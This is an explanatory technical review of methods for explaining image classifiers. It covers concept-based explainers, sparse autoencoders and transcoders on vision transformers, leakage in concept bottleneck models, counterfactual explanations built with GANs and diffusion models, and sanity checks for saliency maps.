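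The new collection has 300 questions about everyday scenes, driving and spatial relations. Six models scored between 0.44 (Gemma3 27B) and 0.60 (Gemini 2.5 Flash). With GPT-5.2 as the judge, the top score was 0.53 or 0.54, depending on the image editor. The models date from 2025 or earlier, so newer ones may do better. In one failure, a model had identified a racket by its strings. The editor replaced the strings with a solid surface, and the model gave the same answer and cited the strings again. Ding and colleagues suggest that it misunderstood the image or relied on what rackets usually look like. Either way the explanation was false, but only relying on what rackets usually look like would mean that the strings had never mattered. They also stress that passing the test doesn't prove an explanation faithful, only that these edits revealed no inconsistency.

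The test is simpler for a plain image classifier with a separate explainer, because the classifier returns a score and nobody has to judge its answer. If the sentence cites a grebe's red eye, a builder can recolour the eye and see how far the score for "western grebe" falls. If the score barely changes, the builder can edit the neck and beak as well, since any one of the cited features may be enough to keep the score high. The builder should also edit something the sentence leaves out, such as the water, because testing only the cited features can't show whether the sentence omitted the main evidence.

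## Reducing a network's features to a few visible concepts

Explanations written in sentences can only describe things people already have words for. Qi, Khorram and Li (2017), in *Embedding Deep Networks into Visual Explanations*, wanted explanations that work even when a network does a task no human expert understands, so they trained their explainer without descriptions, attributes or part labels. The explainer condenses one layer of a trained classifier into a few numbers and shows each number as a heat map. The viewer has to work out what each map highlights and name it.

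In their bird experiments, the frozen classifier was VGG-19, a deeper version of VGG-16, adapted to the same 200 species that Hendricks and colleagues used. One of its late layers produces 4,096 features. The explainer turns them into five numbers, E₁ to E₅, here called concepts, and a linear formula predicts the classifier's score for one species from them:

predicted score = v₁E₁ + v₂E₂ + v₃E₃ + v₄E₄ + v₅E₅

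The score is the classifier's raw score, before it converts its scores into probabilities. Each product vᵢEᵢ is one concept's contribution. For a photograph of a European goldfinch, Qi and colleagues show two heat maps. They read one as golden feathers, which contributes 63.1, and the other as a red forehead, which contributes 15.2. For a green-tailed towhee, the contributions are much closer, at 37.2 for green feathers and 28.5 for a red crown.

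### Building the objective

The explainer's first task is to match the classifier:

score error = average of (predicted score − classifier's score)²

This term alone has a useless solution. The explainer can set E₁ to the goldfinch score, set v₁ to 1 and ignore the other four concepts. The match is then perfect, but the explanation is circular because E₁ is the score it is meant to explain.

Qi and colleagues prevent this by also requiring the concepts to reconstruct the layer they came from. A second small network, the decoder, takes the five numbers and tries to output the original 4,096 features. It can't do this well from copies of the score, because two photographs with the same score can have very different features. But many of the 4,096 features have nothing to do with goldfinches, so five numbers that must reconstruct all of them will encode a lot of irrelevant information.

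The remedy is a penalty that tolerates a few complete failures. Let Q be the average squared error in reconstructing one feature, measured over all training images. The penalty is:

reconstruction penalty = average of log(1 + q × Q) over all the features

The constant q sets how quickly the penalty flattens as the error grows. Suppose q = 10 and a layer has only two features. If both have an error of 1, each adds 2.40, for a total penalty of 4.80. If one has an error of 0 and the other an error of 2, the total penalty is only 3.04, although the errors have the same sum. Training therefore reconstructs some features well and leaves others poorly reconstructed. Since the same five numbers must also predict the score, the features worth reconstructing are mostly those relevant to the score.

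The five concepts could still be near-copies of one another. The pull-away term takes each pair of concepts, computes the cosine similarity of their values across the training images, squares it, and averages over the pairs. Two concepts that always rise and fall in proportion score 1, and two that are never active on the same image score 0. The complete objective is:

loss = score error + β × reconstruction penalty + η × pull-away term + penalties on large weights

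### What five concepts recover

Qi and colleagues trained a separate explainer for each of the 200 species, using 50 photographs of that species and 8,000 of others. Using more than five concepts didn't help, and some of the extra ones had no weight in the formula.

They measured faithfulness, orthogonality and locality. For faithfulness, they replaced the real score with the predicted one and checked whether the classifier's label stayed the same. Orthogonality measures how strongly the heat maps correlate with each other, on a scale where 0 means no correlation and five identical maps would score 2.76. Locality measures how widely a concept's heat map spreads over 15 marked parts of the bird, counting everything outside the bird's box as a sixteenth part. It is an entropy, so a concept confined to one part scores 0.

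| Method | Label unchanged | Correlation between maps | Spread over parts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full objective | 99.99% | 0.66 | 1.97 |
| Score error only | 100.0% | 0.98 | 2.44 |
| Score error and ordinary reconstruction | 99.98% | 0.88 | 2.20 |
| Ordinary reconstruction only | 69.28% | 0.63 | 2.12 |
| A few of the original features, unchanged | 71.53% | 1.21 | 2.11 |

The second row is as faithful as the first, but its concepts overlap more and cover more of the bird. The fourth row has well-separated concepts that don't predict the score. The table doesn't show how much the log penalty and the pull-away term each contribute, because the full objective adds both at once.

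The last row shows why it is useful to train new concepts when the layer already has 4,096 features to choose from. In a test on 30 species, a linear formula using 232 of those features missed the score, which usually lies between 0 and 50, by 1.03 on average. The five trained concepts missed it by 0.17 across all 200 species.

The 99.99% figure is less impressive than it looks, because a formula that always returned a very low score would have left about 99.5% of the labels unchanged. Each test set had 8 to 10 photographs of the species and 2,000 of other birds. The two weak methods did worse than 99.5%, presumably because they scored many other birds too high. The average error also mostly reflects photographs of other species.

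The scene experiment is a fairer test. It covered ten kinds of room, with about 1,000 test images of each room and 4,000 of other scenes. 94.8% of the labels stayed the same. In kitchens, one concept marked cupboards and kitchenware and another marked lamps. In bedrooms, one marked the bed, while the other seemed to respond to rectangles in general. But the concepts were hardly more local than an ordinary heat map for the whole class (2.72 against 2.76).

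Qi and colleagues also checked whether the heat maps were complete. They kept only the highlighted regions, filled in the rest from the surroundings, and ran the classifier again on 30 bird species. The classifier was right on 84.3% of these pictures, compared with 88.0% of the originals and 67.4% of pictures masked with a single heat map for the class. Some of the advantage over the single map may come from keeping more of the picture, since they kept every pixel above 5% of a map's maximum and five maps can easily cover more than one.

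### Who says it is a red forehead?

"Red forehead" is a viewer's guess at what the concept with the contribution of 15.2 responds to, and the maps don't confirm it. If the entropies use natural logarithms, a spread of 1.97 is equivalent to covering about seven of the 16 parts equally. The parts are small and close together, and the average for the 4,096 original features was also 1.97, so this layer may not allow anything sharper. The maps also depend on the method used to draw them, here excitation backpropagation, which traces a concept's activity back to the pixels. Recolouring the forehead, as with the grebe's red eye, would test whether the name is right.

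The other limitation is that each explainer covers only one class. Five numbers can reproduce one score, but Qi and colleagues thought it would generally be difficult to reproduce many scores at once with so few. A classifier with 200 species therefore needs 200 explainers, each with its own concepts. The goldfinch's first concept has no defined relation to the towhee's, so the concepts' contributions can't show why the classifier scored one bird higher than the other. Qi and colleagues published the work in *Artificial Intelligence* in 2021, when vision transformers were starting to replace the networks it was built for.

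### Sparse autoencoders on vision transformers

Most current work of this kind uses sparse autoencoders. The name is confusingly close to Qi and colleagues' "sparse reconstruction autoencoder", but the sparsity is in a different place. A sparse autoencoder has many more concepts than the layer has features, often several times as many, and allows only a few of them to be active at once. A common version works like this:

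concepts z = TopK(W × (x − b))

reconstruction = D × z + b

Here x is the layer's list of features for one patch, W and D are trained matrices, b is a trained offset, and TopK keeps the k largest values and sets the others to zero. If W × (x − b) is [0.2, 3, 0.1, 1.5] and k is 2, the concept values are [0, 3, 0, 1.5]. All of the layer's features count towards the reconstruction error. In Qi and colleagues' method, by contrast, all five concepts can be active at once, and the objective lets many of the layer's features go unreconstructed.

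A sparse autoencoder has so many concepts because a single unit in a network often responds to several unrelated things. A network can store more patterns than it has units by spreading each pattern over several units, and the autoencoder is meant to separate these patterns. Its training doesn't use the class scores, so one autoencoder serves every class. But the training also doesn't link the concepts to any decision, so someone has to find out afterwards which of the thousands of concepts mattered for a label such as "grebe".

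*Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) reduces the features of whole networks to visible concepts. It trains autoencoders on every layer of three vision transformers: CLIP, DINOv2 (which was trained without labels), and a model trained on labelled images. Human annotators examined 6,600 of the resulting concepts. Early layers mostly had concepts for colours and lines, and later layers had more for objects and their parts. Sixteen people from outside the field rated concepts and single units without knowing which was which, and found the concepts easier to interpret in every layer.

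To explain one image, the method picks the concepts in the last layer that affect the class score most. It then moves back one layer at a time, picking the concepts with the largest estimated effect on those already chosen. For a photograph of a Granny Smith apple, the early layers contributed the color green, round shapes appeared by the seventh layer, and a concept specific to Granny Smiths appeared in the tenth.

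The faithfulness test measures how much of the class score remains when only the chosen concepts keep their values. The figures are averages over selections of different sizes, computed on 1,500 ImageNet images.

| What the selection contains | Transformer trained on labels | DINOv2 | CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen concepts | 94.1% | 85.1% | 82.3% |
| Chosen single units | 61.4% | 42.8% | 32.4% |
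| Random concepts | 30.2% | 27.5% | 27.0% |

The gap between concepts and units is large, but the percentages somewhat overstate how well the concepts do. The method can also select the part of a layer that the autoencoder fails to reconstruct, so some of the recovered score may come from a remainder that nobody can name or look at.

An intervention gives better evidence that some of the concepts matter. ImageNet photographs of freight cars often show graffiti, and the method found a graffiti concept feeding into the freight-car concept. Switching off misleading concepts like this one for seven classes barely changed accuracy (84.9% before, 84.8% after), but the transformer became better at telling real members of a class from pictures that showed only the misleading feature. Its score on this task rose from 0.854 to 0.904, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. A method that analyses the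 entire training set of each class reached 0.917, whereas this one needed a single image per class to find the concept.

### How much of the network can concepts replace?

A stricter test puts the concepts into the running network. Each layer of a vision transformer contains an MLP, a block that processes each patch's features separately. In *Can Cross-Layer Transcoders Replace Vision Transformer Activations?*, Chatzoudis, Polyzos and colleagues (2026) replaced these blocks in CLIP with transcoders, which are trained to predict a block's output from sparse concepts. Each transcoder could use concepts from its own layer and all earlier ones. They then ran CLIP with the transcoders in place, so an error in one layer carried over into the next. The table gives accuracy on 100 ImageNet classes for a version of CLIP with 12 layers and large patches.

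| Blocks replaced | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 80.4% |
| All 12 layers, class token only | 80.9% |
| Last five layers, all tokens | 80.4% |
| All 12 layers, all tokens | 68.9% |

The second row's result is less impressive than it may seem, because replacing the blocks only for the class token leaves the processing of every image patch unchanged, and the class token collects its information from those patches. The last row comes closest to replacing the network's blocks with readable concepts, and there accuracy falls by 11.5 percentage points. The drop was smaller for a version of CLIP with smaller patches, from 84.3% to 80.9%, or to 83.1% with a different sparsity rule.

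A replacement network can also be nearly as accurate as the original while labeling some images differently. *Metonymic Circuits for Abstract Concept Grounding in Vision Transformers* (2026) replaced all 12 blocks in CLIP with transcoders and tested the result on simple icons. Accuracy fell only from 74.3% to 72.9%, but the top label matched the original network's on just 90.2% of images. On the other 9.8%, the replacement would have explained a different decision from the one the original made. Anyone who builds such a replacement should report how often it agrees with the original on individual images.

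A method can keep more of the network's behaviour if it doesn't reduce features to concepts. *Seeing Through Circuits* (2026) removes connections between a transformer's attention heads and MLP blocks, separately for each class. On a standard vision transformer, it recovered near-perfect accuracy with fewer than 10% of the connections. The result is a small circuit of the original components, and a viewer still has to find out what each component responds to.

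### Whether people can read the concepts

All these figures concern the network. Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues (2026), in *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, asked how understandable the concepts are. They trained 27 sparse autoencoders, combining three designs, three image encoders and three datasets, and tested each one as follows:

1. Cut the images into a 4×4 grid and have a captioning model describe every cell.
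2. Show a language model the captions from five images that strongly activate a concept, along with the activations, and ask what the concept is.
3. Give the language model that description and the captions of ten other images, and ask it to predict the activation in every cell.
4. Correlate the predictions with the real activations.

A concept that someone can describe well should be predictable from its description. The autoencoders captured between 89% and 99% of the variation in the encoders' features, but their average correlations were only 0.02 to 0.43. One of the lowest-scoring autoencoders, at 0.02, captured 95% of the variation. Other common measures of interpretability didn't agree with this one, and mostly didn't agree with each other.

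A low score may partly reflect poor captions, since a caption can miss the texture or shape that activates a concept. In a small survey, the language model's scores had a correlation of 0.62 with those of human participants, but with only 14 images the true value could be anywhere from 0.13 to 0.87. Nine of the autoencoders were also hardly sparse, with about half of their concepts active at a time. The sparsest design, with under 1% active, scored higher, but still only between 0.28 and 0.43.

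These results are compatible with the blind ratings in the 2025 study, because concepts can be clearer than single units and still be too vague to predict from a description. For builders, good reconstruction is weak evidence that users will understand the concepts. Automatic naming doesn't solve this problem. *Concepts from Representations* (2026) has a multimodal language model describe the images that activate each concept most, summarises the descriptions into candidate names, and discards names with low scores. This saves viewers work, but a name can fit the top images and be wrong about the rest.

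### Classifiers that decide through named concepts

Concepts are much easier to name if the names are chosen before training. *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods* (2025) defines a concept bottleneck model as one that predicts a set of human-labelled concepts from the image and then computes its final label from those predictions alone. For a grebe, it might predict 0.9 for "red eye" and 0.1 for "long flat bill". A user can read the concepts, correct one, and see whether the label changes. The model is a new classifier rather than an explainer for an existing one, and someone has to label the concepts for training.

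The label depends on the concept scores, but the scores may not mean what their names suggest. Suppose a model has to separate equal numbers of grebes and albatrosses, and its only concept is "black back". Both birds have black backs, so the concept should be useless. But if the model gives every grebe 0.8 and every albatross 0.9, the final layer can separate them perfectly by checking whether the score exceeds 0.85, even though both scores indicate a black back. This fault, called leakage, resembles encoding, except that the information about the label is hidden in the size of a score rather than in the choice of pixels.

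*Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (2025) introduced a measure that later benchmarks have adopted. In the form that *CBM-Bench* (2026) uses, the leakage of one concept is:

leakage = max(0, (I(predicted concept, label) − I(true concept, label)) / H(label))

I is mutual information, which STRIPE-X also uses, and H is the initial uncertainty about the label. In the example, the true concept gives no information and the predicted score removes all the uncertainty, so the leakage is 1. Rounding the scores to 0 or 1 would reduce it to 0 here. *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) describes models that use rounded concepts for this reason. But a model can still report a rounded concept wrongly in a way that depends on the class, and *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods* notes that such concepts also leak, though less.

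*Measuring What Matters* (2026) applied the leakage measure to four designs, with one training run each. An ordinary concept bottleneck scored 0.052. A design that represents each concept by a list of numbers scored 0.098, and one that predicts a probability distribution for each concept scored 0.108. The fourth, an energy-based design, scored 0.002, but it predicts the label from the image and not from its concepts, so leakage would not help its predictions. A low leakage score is a good result only when a model predicts the label from its concepts.

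Ordinary testing won't reveal leakage. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) points out that even accurate concepts can leak, and that leakage doesn't directly affect the model's performance. One check is to keep only concepts known to be irrelevant to the label and see whether they still predict it. *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) instead gives each training image the concept labels of another image and retrains the model. The concept labels then carry no information about the image, so a model that still classifies well must be passing the answer through by other means. The paper found strong leakage in a label-free concept bottleneck, whose final layer reads class information from continuous concept scores, and no sign of it in its own design.

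Closing the leak can make a model less accurate when the list of concepts is incomplete. If "red eye" and "white neck" aren't enough to tell two grebes apart, a model needs other information or it will make more mistakes. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) describes models with a side path that carries other image features past the concepts, and notes that making such a model rely on the concepts alone can lower its accuracy substantially. An honest explanation of such a model shows the user how much of the score came through the side path.

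Prototype networks don't use the list of names. Chaofan Chen, Oscar Li and colleagues introduced the best-known one, ProtoPNet, in 2019. It stores small patches from its training photographs for each class. It compares the features of every location in a new image with each stored patch, keeps the best match for each patch, and adds up these matches with trained weights to get the class scores. The explanation for a grebe might be that its head closely matches the head in one training photograph. Because the class scores are calculated from these matches, the explanation shows evidence that the classifier used.

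The user can't see what makes two patches match. The network compares lists of features, and two heads may match because of the red eye, the white neck or the lighting. As with Grad-CAM maps of transformers, a box around the head can also hide evidence that comes from the water.

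## Explaining by changing the image until the decision changes

Recolouring a grebe's red eye by hand tests one feature at a time. Counterfactual methods automate such tests. They search for a small change to the image that makes the classifier give it a different label, then show the original and the changed image side by side. The pair can show a difference in size, colour or shape, which a heat map can't. Nobody has to name the feature beforehand.

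*CounteRGAN* (2020) credits Wachter and colleagues with introducing counterfactuals as explanations of machine-learning models. They treated the search as an optimisation problem. With x for the original image and x′ for the altered one, the usual objective is:

minimise classifier's loss for the new label on x′ + λ × distance between x and x′

The first term falls as the classifier becomes more confident in the new label, and the second keeps the change small.

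### Why the search runs through a generator

Optimising this objective directly over pixels can produce changes that explain nothing. Suppose a linear classifier scores a colour photograph of 224×224 pixels, which is 150,528 numbers between 0 and 1, and its weights have an average size of 0.01. Changing every number by 1/255, a single step of brightness, in whichever direction raises the score would raise it by about 5.9, but nobody could see the difference. Deep networks have the same weakness. *Explainability and Robustness of Deep Visual Classification Models* (Gu, 2022) describes how a barely perceptible change can make a network misclassify an image it had classified correctly.

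The remedy is to search only among realistic images. A generator is a network that turns a list of numbers, called a code, into an image. After training on many photographs of birds, it should turn most codes into something that looks like a bird, and a small change to the code should change something visible, such as the length of the beak. The search then has three steps:

1. Find the code z₀ from which the generator G best redraws the photograph. A second network, the encoder, can often do this in one pass.
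2. Adjust the code by gradient descent to minimise: classifier's loss for the new label on G(z) + λ × ‖z − z₀‖²
3. Decode the final code and show the result next to the original.

A generator narrows the search but doesn't guarantee a useful result. *Designing Counterfactual Generators using Deep Model Inversion* (2021) warns that even with a strong model of realistic images, the search can easily settle on irrelevant changes because the problem is so loosely constrained.

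### CDeepEx and the hair-colour classifier

Feghahati, Shelton and colleagues, in *CDeepEx*, use this kind of search to answer the question "why A and not B?" Their generator trains without the classifier, so it can serve several classifiers. They look for the nearest code at which the two labels are equally likely:

minimise ‖z − z₀‖², subject to:

- log p(A) = log p(B)
- log p(A) and log p(B) are both at least ε above log p(C), for every other label C

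An earlier method, xGEMs, lacks the second condition. On handwritten digits, its search typically ended at an image where A and B were equally likely but a third digit was more likely than either, so the image explained the wrong contrast.

Generators rarely redraw a photograph exactly, so CDeepEx adds the missing detail back:

edited image = G(z) + (photograph − G(z₀))

The paper prints the bracket with the opposite sign, which would not restore the photograph.

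To check that the explanations reflect the classifier and not just the generator, Feghahati and colleagues kept one generator and trained a digit classifier on more and more 8s. As the classifier's accuracy on 8s rose from 0% to 99%, the explanations of why a digit was not an 8 increasingly resembled the strokes a person would add to make it one. They also trained a classifier on data in which every 8 had a grey square in the top-left corner. It recognised only 5% of ordinary 8s, and it classified 77% of the other digits as 8s when the square was added. CDeepEx identified the square as what the other digits lacked. LIME and Grad-CAM didn't, but neither was built for contrasts, so the researchers had to subtract one class's map from another's.

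The best-known result comes from a VGG-16 classifier trained on CelebA, a collection of celebrity portraits, with three labels: "blonde female", "dark-haired female" and "dark-haired male". The classifier was 95% accurate. To explain why a woman was given one hair-colour label and not the other, CDeepEx mainly changed her eyes. The xGEMs explanations changed most of the face, and changed the eyes in the opposite direction. CDeepEx gave consistent results with a generator trained on a different collection of faces, so the finding doesn't depend on one generator.

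Feghahati and colleagues then lightened the eyes in a photograph by hand, and the probability of "blonde female" rose. They conclude that the network had learned eye colour and not hair colour, which is more than the experiment shows. In their plots, the probability of "blonde female" stays between roughly 0.04 and 0.08 and that of "dark-haired female" stays above 0.9, so even the lightest eyes did not come close to changing the label. The eyes evidently contribute to the decision, but showing that they contribute more than the hair would require recolouring the hair as well.

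### Putting the classifier into the generator's training

A generator trained only on images may never learn to draw a detail that the classifier depends on. Two methods address this by including the frozen classifier in the generator's training.

In *Explanation by Progressive Exaggeration*, Singla, Pollack and colleagues (2019) train a generator that receives an image and a requested score. Given a face that scores 0.2 for "smiling", it can produce versions that should score 0.3, 0.4 and so on up to 0.9. The explanation is this series of images, which shows the smile growing. Training combines three aims:

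total loss = realism loss + score loss + 100 × (redrawing loss + return loss)

The realism loss comes from a discriminator, a network trained to distinguish generated images from real ones while the generator is trained to make images that the discriminator classifies as real. This pairing is called a generative adversarial network (GAN). The score loss penalises the gap between the requested score and the classifier's score. The redrawing loss trains the generator to reproduce the original image when the requested score equals that image's score, and the return loss trains it to recover the original image from an altered version. After training, the generator can produce an explanation without a search.

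Singla and colleagues tested the method on faces and chest X-rays. A face-recognition network judged the altered face to be the same person in 85.3% of cases for smiling and 72.2% for age. For a classifier that detects enlarged hearts, raising the requested score made the heart in the X-ray larger, although the generator had no description of what the disease looks like. Heart size still differed significantly between generated and real diseased X-rays.

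They also trained a smile classifier on data in which every smiling face was male. When they requested a lower smile score, 35% of the altered faces changed gender according to a separate gender classifier, compared with 8% for a smile classifier trained on balanced data. For a higher score, the figures were 12% and 7%. These figures show the bias, but it is hard to see in the pictures. Crowd workers shown the biased classifier's series answered "smile and gender" instead of "smile" only 12.5% of the time.

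This generator finds only one way to change the image to get the other label, as *DISSECT* (2021) points out, and it may change several features together. In *Explaining in Style* (2021), Lang and colleagues present StylEx, which separates these features. It builds on StyleGAN2, a generator controlled by thousands of numbers called style coordinates, many of which each change one visible attribute. During training, the generator receives the classifier's output along with the image's code, and a classifier loss trains it to redraw the image so that the class probabilities match those of the original.

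A procedure called AttFind then selects the coordinates that matter to the classifier:

1. Move each coordinate up and down in many images and record the average change in the class score.
2. Keep the coordinate with the largest effect.
3. Set aside the images on which this coordinate alone had a large effect, and repeat with the rest.

Glasses were the top attribute for a classifier that estimates whether a face looks old or young. Lang and colleagues measured how often changing up to ten attributes flipped the label on 1,000 images, and repeated the test with a generator trained without the classifier.

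| Classifier | Flipped, generator trained without classifier | Flipped, StylEx |
|---|---|---|
| Perceived gender | 82.7% | 83.2% |
| Perceived age | 93.0% | 93.9% |
| Cat or dog | 15.7% | 25.0% |
| Species of wild cat | 18.9% | 66.7% |
| Healthy or sick leaf | 58.2% | 91.2% |
| Eye disease in retinal images | 0.0% | 100% |

The classifier adds almost nothing for faces, because any good face generator can already draw glasses and beards. But without the classifier, every generated retina looked healthy, so no change to the code could show the disease. Cats and dogs differ in so many ways that flipping the decision on 94% of those images took 40 attributes.

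Using StylEx will probably take some work. The replication *[Re] Explaining in Style* had to rebuild the training procedure because the code for it was missing.

### Diffusion models

Most recent methods replace the GAN with a diffusion model, a network trained to remove noise from images. To make a counterfactual, these methods add noise to the photograph, then remove it step by step, using the classifier's gradient to steer each step towards the new label. This is difficult because the classifier was trained on clean images but has to classify noisy ones. DiME, an early method, finishes the whole denoising process at every step to get a clean image, which is slow. FastDiME estimates the clean image in a single step, which is faster but less accurate. *Concept-based Visual Counterfactual Explanations with Diffusion Models* (Oueslati, Kirilenko and colleagues, 2026) avoids a separate classifier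 for noisy images and lets users switch named concepts on or off while the model generates the image.

*FiRe* (Zeng, Guo and colleagues, 2026) refines the image up to 15 times at a single, moderate noise level. A separately trained network predicts the clean image in one step, and refinement stops when the new label's probability reaches 0.85. The classifier's gradient also determines a mask that confines the visible changes to one region. In an ablation without the mask, the usual approach of gradually lowering the noise changed the hair and background as well as the mouth when adding or removing a smile.

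*FiRe* takes 6.4 minutes for 1,000 small portraits, about a third of the time *MaskDiME* (2026) needs. *MaskDiME* also uses masks based on the classifier's gradient but needs no training, while training *FiRe*'s generator took 8.5 to 20.4 hours per dataset on four graphics cards. On larger portraits, *FiRe* flipped the "smile" label in 99.9% of cases and *MaskDiME* in 99.4%. *FiRe* also removed pacemakers, which a classifier can use as a shortcut, from chest X-rays and flipped the label every time.

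The mask makes the pictures tidy but limits in advance what they can show. For the smile task, it keeps only the largest connected patch among the 5% of pixels with the strongest gradients. If a classifier relies on both the mouth and something in the background, the picture will probably show only one of them.

### How the usual measures mislead

*From Visual Explanations to Counterfactual Explanations with Latent Diffusion* (2025) groups the usual measures under validity, closeness and realism. Validity is mostly the flip rate, the share of images whose label changes. Invisible noise can easily produce a high flip rate, and using a generator doesn't fully prevent this. *Towards Desiderata-Driven Design of Visual Counterfactual Explainers* (Bender, Herrmann and colleagues, 2025) demonstrated the problem by training a copy of the classifier, from new starting weights, to imitate the original.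 A change to something that generally matters should flip the copy's label too, so a change that flips only the original's label probably exploits a quirk of its particular weights.

In one experiment, a small copyright tag was added to portraits so that it correlated with smiling. The table also shows how useful the counterfactuals were for repairing the classifier. A simulated user who knew the true labels corrected the counterfactuals, and the classifier was then retrained on them.

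| Method | Labels flipped | Flips that carried over to the copy | Errors removed by retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| DiME | 88.5% | 12.4% | 3.0% |
| FastDiME | 57.5% | 14.8% | 8.3% |
| ACE | 34.0% | 55.9% | 37.8% |
| SCE | 94.0% | 100% | 69.6% |

DiME had the second-highest flip rate, but only about 11% of all its attempts flipped the decisions of both networks, and its images were nearly useless for repair. ACE, which filters direct changes to the image through a diffusion model, flipped far fewer labels but helped much more with repair.

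SCE is Bender and colleagues' own method. It searches on a smoothed copy of the classifier, so a test that uses another copy favours it, but the repair results support the same conclusion. A flip that doesn't carry over to another copy isn't necessarily false, because the original classifier does respond to that change. A developer worried about attacks would want to know about it.

Other methods are also designed to keep such quirks out of the search. *DocVCE* (2025) describes one that combines the classifier's gradients with those of a second classifier trained to resist small perturbations. The resulting image may then partly reflect the features the second classifier relies on.

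Closeness measures include the difference in pixels, whether a face still looks like the same person, and the number of other attributes that changed. All of them can penalise a faithful explanation. If a smile classifier relies on gender, a faithful counterfactual may have to change the person's apparent gender, which counts as a failure to preserve identity. The smallest change is not always the clearest either. Bender and colleagues give the example of a face on the border between "smiling" and "serious", where a definite change to the mouth explains more than faint changes to unrelated pixels.

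Papers usually measure realism with the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), which compares the features of a set of generated images with those of a set of real ones. Lower is better, and a method that hardly changes the photograph does well. FID has little to do with the classifier, as Singla and colleagues' ablation shows. When they trained the age generator without the score loss, which ties it to the classifier, the FID improved from 53.4 to 44.9, and the share of faces recognised as the same person rose from 72.2% to 99.4%.

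### When the generator can't draw the cue

If the classifier relies on a detail that the generator can't draw, the search either fails, as it did for retinal images, or flips the label by changing something else, which is worse because it looks like a success.

The basic check is to redraw test images without editing them and compare the classifier's scores for the originals and the redrawn versions. If the classifier switches many diseased retinas to "healthy" after redrawing, the generator is losing the evidence of disease. For CDeepEx, this check must use the generator's output before the missing detail is added back. Once that detail is restored, the redrawn image is identical to the original, so the scores match even if the generator drew it badly. The restored detail also stays in every edited image, so no counterfactual could remove a pacemaker that the generator can't draw.

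Classifier scores alone can't show whether StylEx has redrawn an image faithfully. Its generator receives the classifier's output, so it could add typical signs of a disease to an image with a high score instead of reproducing the signs that were there. Comparing the positions of a few known lesions before and after redrawing would reveal such changes.

### When features change together

Generators learn which features occur together. If most blond people in the training photographs are women, moving the code towards "blond" may also make the face more feminine, whether or not the classifier responds to gender. Singla and colleagues' gender changes may also come from the generator rather than the classifier, since they note that a GAN trained on biased data reproduces the bias.

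To find out, a builder can test each change separately, editing only the hair, then only the face, and comparing the classifier's scores. As a control, the builder can run the same generator with a classifier known to ignore gender. If the faces still change gender, the generator is causing the change. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) recommends several counterfactuals per image, each ideally changing a single concept.

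Bender, Kunz and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Fast and Disentangled Counterfactuals for Visual Foundation Models*, build this separation into their method, DiDAE. A frozen general-purpose vision network turns the image into features, and a diffusion model learns to turn such features back into images. A dictionary supplies directions in the feature space, for example the concepts of a sparse autoencoder. An edit moves the features along one direction:

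new features = old features + δ × direction

DiDAE requires no gradient search and is up to 2,000 times faster than the leading alternative. It doesn't guarantee that a direction has a single meaning, but users can judge this from the edited images.

They tried it on a classifier that separates freight cars from passenger cars, using a public dictionary of 6,144 concepts. The concept most active on these photographs was "trains", which doesn't explain the decision. When they instead ranked concepts by how often an edit flipped the real classifier's decision, rail tracks and graffiti came near the top. The pictures also showed that the "tracks" concept was misnamed, since it meant a central view down a receding track rather than rails in general. Retraining with these counterfactuals raised the average accuracy across groups with and without the cue from 96.4% to 97.2%, which removed about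 a fifth of the remaining errors.

### When the generator repairs what the classifier ignores

A generator also introduces changes that come from its training rather than from the classifier. Singla and colleagues found that their generator preserved the shape and size of the lungs but reproduced fine anatomy, such as the collar bones, poorly. A doctor comparing the original and altered X-rays might conclude that the collar bones influenced the diagnosis.

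Showing the edited image next to the redrawn, unedited one removes most of these differences, because both have been through the generator. A builder can test the remaining differences by restoring parts of the original image one at a time. If restoring the original collar bones doesn't change the score, they probably played no role, though the builder should also try restoring several parts together.

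In *Generating Medical Image Counterfactuals using Causal Explanations*, Kelly, Yaacov and colleagues (2026) object to using a generator at all. They argue that it explains one black box with another, so a user can't tell whether a change reflects the classifier, the generator's idea of a realistic image or an accident of the search. Their method has no generator. For a brain scan classified as healthy, it finds the most similar scan classified as showing a tumour and extracts the smallest set of pixels that was enough for that label. It then shifts the values inside a small rectangle of the healthy scan towards the values of those pixels, enlarging the rectangle if necessary, until the label changes. On brain scans and photographs of skin lesions, the altered images were closer to the originals than those from generators.

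Kelly and colleagues accept that the result may not look like a real tumour, since their aim is to audit the classifier. But a slightly brighter rectangle mostly shows how small an edit is enough to change the label. A doctor learns less from it about which kind of tissue the classifier associates with tumours.

*Counterfactual Contrastive Analysis* (He and Gori, 2026), by contrast, leaves out the classifier. Its generator learns what distinguishes images of patients from images of healthy people, then swaps only those features. He and Gori present this as protection against the classifier's biases, and it may well suit someone studying the disease. But it can't explain a classifier, because it would produce the same images for a classifier that recognised patients by their pacemakers as for one that recognised them by their hearts.

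## Testing whether an explanation matches the classifier

A builder has to test whether an explanation is faithful, because nobody can tell by looking at it. The five automatic tests described here are all better at detecting bad explanations than at confirming good ones.

### Randomising the classifier's weights

If a saliency map reflects what a classifier has learned, it should change when that learning is erased. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested this in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* by replacing a trained network's weights with random numbers, layer by layer from the output back to the input. After each step, they redrew the map and measured its similarity to the original.

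For a photograph of a junco, a small bird, the input gradient and Grad-CAM maps changed as random values replaced the network's trained weights. Guided backpropagation, a gradient method that discards negative values as it works back through the layers, still produced an image of the same bird when every weight was random. Guided Grad-CAM, the sharpened version of Grad-CAM, did too. An edge detector, which marks abrupt changes in brightness without using a classifier, produces very similar images.

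Adebayo and colleagues also trained a network on shuffled labels until it had memorised more than 95% of them, then compared its maps with those of a network trained on the true labels. If a map of a CT scan stays the same when the diagnoses are random, it can't explain anything about the diagnosis. The gradient and Grad-CAM maps changed again, while guided backpropagation still marked most of a handwritten digit as positive evidence.

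The result can depend on how one compares the maps. Some methods, such as integrated gradients, multiply gradients by pixel values, so the outline of the bird remains in the product whatever the weights are. After randomisation, maps from these methods still correlated with the originals when Adebayo and colleagues ignored the sign of each value, but the correlation dropped to about zero almost immediately when they kept the signs.

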